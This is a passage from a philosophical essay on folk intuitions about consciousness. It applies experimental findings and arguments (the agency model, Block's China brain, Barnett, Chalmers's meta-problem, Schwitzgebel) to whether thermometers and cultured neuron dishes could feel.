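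### Quick judgements and slower ones

People usually answer a questionnaire after some thought, and their first reaction may be different. In *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, Arico, Fiala and colleagues propose that a few simple features, such as eyes, distinctive motion and interactive behaviour, automatically incline us to attribute conscious states to a thing. They call this the agency model. We can overrule the inclination, but doing so should take time.

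They tested this by asking people to decide, as fast as they could, whether various kinds of things, including insects, could have certain mental states. Participants attributed conscious states only to the kinds that typically have the features, and they took longer to deny conscious states to those kinds than to others. On the agency model, the delay is the time it takes to overrule the first reaction.

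A simpler explanation for the delay is that people take longer over hard questions, and whether an ant feels pain is a harder question than whether a cloud does. People might therefore hesitate about the ant because they are unsure, rather than because they are suppressing an automatic inclination to say yes.

The robot might seem to be a counterexample to the agency model, since it moves about and reacts to things but people deny that it feels pain. Fiala, Arico and Nichols answer that people had time to remember that robots don't have feelings. Sytsma accepts that people probably did think before answering about the robot. But when he and Machery tried to make participants think harder, for instance by printing the story so that it was hard to read, most still said that the robot saw blue. The agency model could therefore be right about people's first reactions but explain little about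 the opinions they reach after thinking.

### What the judgements depend on

Researchers have suggested that, besides cues of agency, people judge whether a thing can feel by whether the state in question feels good or bad, by what the thing does, or by whether it has a body of flesh.

Sytsma and Machery first proposed that non-philosophers associate experience with pleasant or unpleasant states. This would explain why people think a robot can see red, which is neutral, but can't feel pain. Some results about smells seemed to support this, because people found it less plausible that the robot could smell vomit or bananas than that it could smell something neutral. But after more experiments, Sytsma gave up the idea.

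He now prefers an explanation based on where people think colours and pains are. They think redness is in the box, where a robot with a camera can detect it, but that pain is in an injured part of a body, and a robot has no flesh to contain it. Reuter and Sytsma found support for this using a story about wounded soldiers who notice nothing until the battle is over. Asked to choose, 70.2% of participants said that such a soldier has pain during the battle but doesn't feel it, and the rest said that he has no pain. Later studies suggest that people's views about pain depend strongly on context, so they probably have other ideas of pain too.

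The best support for the explanation based on what a thing does comes from a study involving an enchanted chair. Knobe and Prinz told participants that a sorceress had given the chair a mind, and that it plans, makes requests and complains when people carry them out badly. When asked whether it could feel happy or sad, participants gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for the company. Evidently people don't require a thing to have flesh if it behaves enough like someone with feelings. However, telling participants that the chair has a mind comes close to telling them that it can feel.

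The robot is evidence on the other side. It avoids the box that shocked it, much as a person in pain would, yet people still say it felt nothing. This may be partly because it doesn't cry out or complain, but most researchers think its material also matters. Reuter finds "some consensus" that physical make-up is a central factor in these judgements, and mentions one paper that disagrees.

People can be unsure whether something feels even when it has both the right material and the right behaviour. In 2021, Sytsma and Melissa Snater asked participants to imagine that scientists scan them and build an exact physical duplicate, including the brain. On average, participants rated the statement that the duplicate would feel pain when injured at 4.25 out of 7, and the statement that it would dream at 3.98. They didn't rate any purely bodily features, so some may have doubted that the copying would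 work. But if they accepted the story, they were unsure about the experiences of something made of human flesh that does everything they do, so how a thing came into existence may also matter to people.

No single explanation fits all of these results. People seem to use several kinds of evidence and weigh them differently depending on the question. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, warns that experiments with "artificial experiencers" such as robots have limitations. Wyrwa goes further and argues that comparing one or two states, such as seeing red and feeling pain, can't show whether ordinary people have a concept of experience in the philosophical sense. This is a serious problem for claims about the concept, but it matters less here because we mainly need to know what makes people say that a dish of neurons can or can't feel.

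### Applying this to the thermometer

A thermometer has no face, doesn't move and has no goal. It isn't made of flesh, and it does nothing that a suffering person or animal does. We should therefore expect, on all the explanations, that people will deny it feelings, and do so quickly because they have no first impression to overrule.

People might still accept that a thermometer "senses" heat, as many accept that the robot sees red. If the findings about the robot also apply to thermometers, people would mean only that the thermometer registers temperature.

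The agency model also implies that printing a pair of eyes on the thermometer's case would make people slightly slower to deny that it feels warmth, even though the circuit would be unchanged. An experiment could test this. A thermostat more plausibly has a goal, and it does interact with its surroundings, but too slowly for anyone watching to notice.

### Applying it to the dish

Like a thermometer, a neuron culture has no face, and without a microscope it looks like a thin layer under some fluid. If people relied only on cues of agency, they would deny feelings to both just as readily. When they hesitate over the neurons, it must be for some other reason.

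People seem to be troubled by the culture because its cells are neurons. Being alive and made of flesh doesn't set it apart from other living tissue. Reuter describes two studies that may help explain this reaction to neurons. In one, 81% of participants agreed that activity in a particular part of the brain fully explains the properties of pain. In the other, people who drew where consciousness is located mostly marked a small area at the front of the brain. Anyone who holds both beliefs could easily suppose that a small piece of cortex feels something by itself.

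Human origin may matter too. The character closest to a human culture in Gray and colleagues' survey is the seven-week-old fetus, which is alive and human but does almost nothing an observer could see. According to Reuter, people in such studies rate fetuses lower than babies or adults but still attribute some feelings to them. They generally attribute none to the dead, so being human isn't enough without being alive. The comparison is imperfect because a fetus can become a person, and opinions about abortion may affect how people rate it. People also attribute some feelings to frogs and beetles, so a living culture might not need to be human for people to think it can feel.

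The moral attitudes in the survey suggest another way that human origin could affect judgments about experience. People would find it more painful to harm the characters to which they attribute more experience. They may want to protect these characters because they think the characters can feel, but the influence could also run the other way. Someone who already dislikes the idea of experimenting on human brain tissue may for that reason be more willing to believe that it suffers.

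*Feeling robots and human zombies* considers whether robots that look human are unsettling because they seem to have human minds. Human brain cells in a machine could be unsettling for a similar reason, and a person who feels uneasy about them may take that unease as a sign that they have experiences.

Names probably matter as well. "Eight hundred thousand mouse cells" describes a group, while "mini-brain" describes a single thing, of a kind people have only known as part of an animal or a person. The studies of companies suggest that people prefer to divide a group's mental states among its members. That is hard to do with cells, which nobody thinks of as individuals with minds, so a plural description may discourage people from attributing feelings, and a singular one may remove the obstacle. The word "sentience" in the title of the Pong paper would also make readers who take it in its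 usual sense more likely to attribute feelings to the cells.

People see no movement in a dish of neurons, but they do see it in a video of the game the neurons play. The paddle in Pong seems to be trying to reach the ball, and the character in Doom seems to be hunting. Similar movement led Heider and Simmel's viewers to describe cardboard shapes as frightened or angry. When people read in the caption that human neurons are in control, they attribute the purposeful movement to the cells.

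Someone watching a video of the Pong experiment can't tell from the paddle's movement how much the neurons contribute. Human cells ended up playing only slightly better than fluid without any cells, a difference too small to see in a short clip. The paddle in an ordinary game of Pong also chases the ball, but people don't think the computer chip controlling it has feelings. If the video makes people more inclined to think that a culture of neurons feels, that is probably partly because of what they already believe about brains.

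Descriptions of the training may be less persuasive than they look. A culture that misses fewer balls, and so gets less noise, is like the robot that avoids the box that shocked it, and people didn't accept the robot's behaviour as evidence of pain. If they react differently to the culture, the more likely reason is that it is made of neurons, not that it avoids something.

A fairly simple experiment could separate these influences. Several groups would watch the same clip of Pong but read that different things controlled the paddle: human neurons, mouse neurons, kidney cells or a computer chip. Half of those who read about neurons would see the words "neuron culture", and the other half "mini-brain". Other groups would read the same descriptions without watching the clip. The experimenters would then ask whether the thing in control could see the ball and, separately, whether it could feel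 pain, because people may well say that a dish of neurons sees the ball without meaning that it feels anything.

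## How far these intuitions can be trusted

If people think a thermometer feels nothing because it has no face, flesh or goals, and hesitate over a dish because it holds human neurons, we can explain both judgements without knowing whether either thing has experience. Philosophers use explanations of this kind in debunking arguments, which try to show that a belief is unjustified by showing where it came from. Here the argument is:

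1. Certain cues, such as eyes, purposeful movement, flesh and human origin, produce our judgements about which things feel.
2. Those cues don't track experience.
3. If the cues behind a judgement don't track experience, the judgement is no evidence about experience.
4. So our judgements about which things feel are no evidence about which things feel.

Premise 3 follows from Bayes' theorem. If we would be just as likely to say the thermometer has no experience whether or not it had any, our saying so doesn't change the odds that it has experience.

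### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is only partly right. The experiments show that cues shift people's judgements, but they don't rule out other influences. Someone might also deny experience to a thermometer because the human body keeps regulating its temperature in dreamless sleep. That reason has to be answered on its merits. The debunking argument applies only to whatever confidence people still have when they run out of reasons.

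Premise 2 is too sweeping. A dog with a burnt paw keeps its weight off the paw, stays away from the stove and may give up food to avoid being burnt again. In people, such flexible avoidance usually accompanies pain that they can report. Dogs share much of our ancestry and have similar nervous systems, so this behavior is probably a sign of pain in them too.

Avoidance becomes a less reliable sign of pain the further a case is from ordinary ones. A robot that avoids a box that shocked it probably feels no pain. A patient who wakes during surgery under a paralysing drug may be in severe pain without showing any avoidance.

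We formed our judgements about feeling on people and animals. When we apply them to very different things, they can seem just as certain but may be less reliable. Thermistors have a similar limitation. The formula with a single constant β fits well near the temperatures at which the manufacturer measured β. Far outside that range, the display still shows tenths of a degree, but the reading may be wrong by several degrees.

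*The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) gives a reason to doubt these intuitions. Evolution and social life probably shaped our opinions about minds, and neither put much pressure on us to be right about cases outside daily life. People benefited from predicting what a bear would do, but not from being right about whether a layer of cells in fluid has experience.

Even if all the premises were true, debunking the judgement that a thermometer feels nothing wouldn't show that it feels something. The judgement would be no evidence about whether the thermometer feels anything, but it could still be correct, just as a stopped clock may happen to show the right time.

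### Why the argument cuts both ways

People who worry about neuron cultures can argue that sceptics dismiss the dish only because it has no face and doesn't move, and sceptics can reply that the worry arises only because the cells are human and journalists call them a mini-brain. Both may be right, so neither side can discredit the other's intuition this way and still treat its own as evidence.

The intuition that neurons are special is easy to challenge. The human gut has far more neurons than the cultures that played Pong, yet hardly anyone feels uneasy about what a gut might experience. So people who feel uneasy about the cultures can't be reacting to neurons alone, and may be reacting to the thought of a brain.

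Every undisputed case of experience involves neurons. This would be just as true if nobody found a dish of neurons disturbing, so debunking that feeling doesn't weaken the argument from known cases.

### A nation that imitates a brain

Philosophers have also used intuitions about strange systems as evidence against whole theories. The best-known example is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in connecting inputs, other mental states and behaviour.

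In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block starts by imagining a human body with a hollow head. Inside the head, nerves from the sense organs switch on lights, and buttons control the muscles. A card on the wall shows the system's present state. A group of tiny men work there, each with one simple task. For example, if the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together, the men follow a table that describes how you would respond to any input.

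Block then gives these tasks to the population of China, which he puts at a billion. For an hour, each person communicates by radio with the others and with the artificial body, while satellites display the state card. If functionalism is true and the table is adequate, pinching the body would make the whole system feel pain, in addition to anything the citizens feel, which many people find absurd.

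People's intuitions about whether the Chinese nation could have a mind may simply be reactions to its size, and a real imitation of a person would have to be much larger. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* accepts that China has too few people for the task, but treats the story as clear enough for us to ask whether the system has mental states like ours. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports an objection by Paul and Patricia Churchland that an adequate imitation would need at least 10^30,000,000 participants. Such a number could arise because a hundred million light sensors, each either on or off, have 2^100,000,000 possible patterns, or about 10^30,000,000, and a table covering every input needs an entry for each pattern. Nobody can picture that many people, so our reaction to a billion tells us little about a system that really matched a person.

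The nation would also be very slow. Block answers that speed shouldn't matter, since we might meet creatures that seem almost lifeless until we watch a time-lapse film and see them talking. This is a good answer, but it also shows how easily speed can mislead us about minds, and size might mislead us in the same way.

Block supports his intuition with an argument. He admits that no physical mechanism seems likely to have experience, "least of all a brain". But we know that we have both brains and experience, so we can set aside our doubts about brains. We have no such knowledge about the nation. Its winces aren't good evidence of pain either, because its builders designed it to wince when we would. He concludes that we should reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence if we have no independent reason to believe the consequence, can't explain the absurdity away, and have no good reason to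 believe the doctrine.

Block also considers whether we doubt that the nation has experience because its parts have minds of their own. He imagines tiny aliens flying spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons. You eat food made of these ships, and after a few years you consist mostly of them. Your synapses work as before, and Block thinks you would still feel pain. He suggests that we doubt the nation has experience partly because it lacks our psychology and neurophysiology, which he considers a reasonable ground for doubt.

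Barnett (2008), in *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, thinks the source of these intuitions is more general. On his account, when we think of something as made of parts, we find it absurd that it could be a subject of experience. Two people may each feel a pinch, but it seems impossible for the pair to feel one. The same goes for a pair of carrots or a pair of neurons. The idea seems no less absurd if we add more people, or if two people do the work of the two halves of a brain.

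Barnett then imagines goggles that show a human body as separate particles with vast spaces between them. He finds the idea that this cloud of particles could feel something as absurd as the idea that a galaxy could. Leibniz's mill may be persuasive for the same reason, since a visitor walking around inside a machine can't help noticing its parts.

If Barnett is right, he undermines Block's defence. The intuition about the nation would be one instance of a general intuition that nothing made of parts can have experience. Anyone who believes that a brain has experience must reject the general intuition, and can't then rely on it for the nation. Barnett claims only that we can't accept some instances of the general intuition and reject others as we like, not that the intuition is false.

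His evidence is mostly his own reactions, which other people may not share. Most people easily believe that a dog feels pain. He answers that they picture the dog as one solid thing, or as a body with someone inside it. That is plausible, though nobody seems to have tested it. His objection to Block is still strong, because our intuition is wrong about the brain, the only mechanism we can check. Block is still right that we have no independent reason to think the nation feels anything. That justifies not believing that it does, which is weaker than believing that it doesn't.

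Barnett's explanation may also account for some of the effect of calling a neuron culture a "mini-brain", since the name hides the parts.

### Why people find consciousness puzzling

A more ambitious debunking argument concerns our belief that anything, including ourselves, has experience. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) begins by asking why people say things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical", a question he calls the meta-problem. Saying such things is behaviour, so psychology and neuroscience should be able to explain it, even if they can't explain why experience exists.

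*No Problem* (2019) questions whether people in general find consciousness puzzling, using a cross-cultural study that extends the experiments with the robot that sees red. Chalmers thinks the robot results show only that people are more likely to take "pain" than "see" as the name of a feeling. People could therefore understand particular feelings well without having a general concept that covers them all.

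Suppose that scientists fully explain our beliefs about consciousness in terms of brain mechanisms, and that consciousness plays no part in the explanation. We would then have the same beliefs whether or not we were conscious, so they would be true only by luck. Philosophers have made similar arguments against belief in gods and in objective moral truths.

Illusionists conclude that experience, in the philosophers' sense, probably doesn't exist. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, grants that we have a powerful intuition that it does, but thinks the rational policy for now is not to trust the intuition.

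Chalmers is a realist, meaning he thinks experience exists. He replies that something left out of an explanation can still be relevant. Physicists could explain your belief that there is a table in front of you by describing only particles, but the table still causes your belief, because those particles make it up. Experience might similarly play the causal role in the brain processes behind our reports. Chalmers considers this the most promising view, though nobody has worked out how experience could play exactly that role. He also suggests that we are directly acquainted with our own experience, so our beliefs about it can be justified whatever caused them.

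Chalmers rejects illusionism because people obviously feel pain. Illusionists answer that their theory predicts he would find this obvious. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) argues that realists can't show that this premise has the kind of support their argument needs. In *Inflate and Explode* (2020), Schwitzgebel accuses illusionists of adding dubious requirements to the idea of consciousness, such as that we can't doubt it, and then denying that anything meets them. Papineau, a physicalist, agrees with Chalmers that the key is to explain why consciousness puzzles us, but thinks ordinary physicalism already offers a natural way to do it.

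The realist replies protect beliefs about our own experience much better than they protect judgements about thermometers and dishes. You may be directly acquainted with your own pain, and the pain may help to cause your belief that you are in pain. But nobody is directly acquainted with a thermometer's lack of experience, and if it did have a faint experience, you would still see the same digits and believe the same things about it. So a realist can be certain about pain and still accept the debunking argument about small devices.

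### Every theory offends common sense somewhere

Critics often reject a theory because it implies that something is conscious when that seems absurd. Schwitzgebel argues that every detailed theory of the mind implies something that most people would confidently call false. He thinks this is because common sense about the mind contradicts itself, so no consistent theory can fit all of it.

Materialists, who think that everything is physical, have to decide what pain is. If pain is a particular state of human brains, an alien with hydraulics instead of neurons can't feel it, even if the alien screams when injured. If pain is whatever plays a certain role between injury and behaviour, a suitable arrangement of beer cans and windmills could be in pain. Some materialists avoid both results by saying that a state counts as pain if it normally plays that role in the creature's species or group.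 But what is normal for a group depends on who is in it, so killing enough of the others could end a survivor's pain without physically affecting the survivor.

Materialists also have trouble denying that the United States has experience. The country as a whole gathers and stores information, spies on rivals and responds to threats. Schwitzgebel considers it possible that the country is conscious, but doesn't conclude that it is. He suspects that we dismiss the idea mainly out of prejudice against large or spread-out things whose workings we can see.

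The alternatives to materialism also conflict with intuition. Descartes believed that only humans had immaterial souls, which implied that cats had no more feeling than clockwork. Dualists who think animals have souls too must say which things lack them. Idealists deny that there is a material world, and Chalmers's position led him to suggest that even a thermostat might have experience.

Schwitzgebel's evidence is a survey of theories philosophers have proposed so far, and someone might yet produce a sensible one. But if he is even nearly right, a single strange consequence can't refute a theory, because its rivals have strange consequences too, and we would have to compare the theories. One that implies a pair of inverters has a faint experience may offend common sense no more than one that implies the alien feels no pain.

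He doesn't want to abandon common sense. No instrument detects consciousness, and simplicity doesn't clearly favour one theory, so he thinks we have no better tool. For example, he gives almost no credence to the view that people have souls for exactly seventeen minutes from their eighteenth birthday. That is sensible, but the lack of a better tool doesn't make common sense accurate about thermometers. The view about souls also has nothing in its favour, whereas Chalmers has at least given an argument about thermostats.

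### What earlier arguments lose without the intuition

Several arguments about consciousness use the intuition that some simple or strange system feels nothing. They lose different amounts without it.

| Argument | What it takes for granted | What remains without the intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Small network argument | Two connected neurons have no experience | Theorists must accept tiny experiences or add a condition |
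| Aaronson's grid | A grid of logic gates has no experience | Φ can grow without limit in a system that does nothing useful |
| Putnam's rock | Rocks have no minds | If a rock runs every program, running a program can't explain why you have one experience and not another |
| The replayed brain | Scattered neurons can't see green | Theorists must say whether neurons have to influence one another |
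| The circuit that notices a missing pulse | Thirty bits of memory feel nothing | Passing the test doesn't require anything like a brain |
| The objection from livers | Liver cells feel nothing | People who worry only about neurons need a criterion other than life |

Doubts about these intuitions weaken the small network argument most, because Herzog and colleagues use the intuition to show that recurrence is not sufficient for consciousness. If Barnett is right that a pair of neurons seems unable to feel because we think of it as a pair, the same thought would count against billions of neurons being able to feel, so our reaction gives us no reason to think that the pair lacks something a brain has.

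The argument from Putnam's rock would lose the least force if these intuitions proved unreliable. Even someone who accepts that rocks have experience must explain why a person sees red at one moment and green at the next, and a theory that implies the person's brain runs every program at once can't explain this.

The evidence from dreamless sleep depends on the intuition too. A sleeper's report on waking is evidence about the person, not about each small part. A defender of tiny experiences can therefore say that the circuit that regulates the sleeper's temperature has a faint experience of its own, which the sleeper can't report because it doesn't belong to the sleeper. To rule this out, we have to assume that such parts feel nothing by themselves, which is what we wanted evidence for.

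Someone who still thinks that the parts feel nothing can argue from simplicity. If every regulating circuit and every pair of neurons had its own experience, each of us would contain billions of subjects that nobody could ever detect, and believing in them would explain nothing that we observe. This argument doesn't depend on how absurd the idea feels. It is a reason not to believe that a thermometer's chip has experiences, but it doesn't rule them out.
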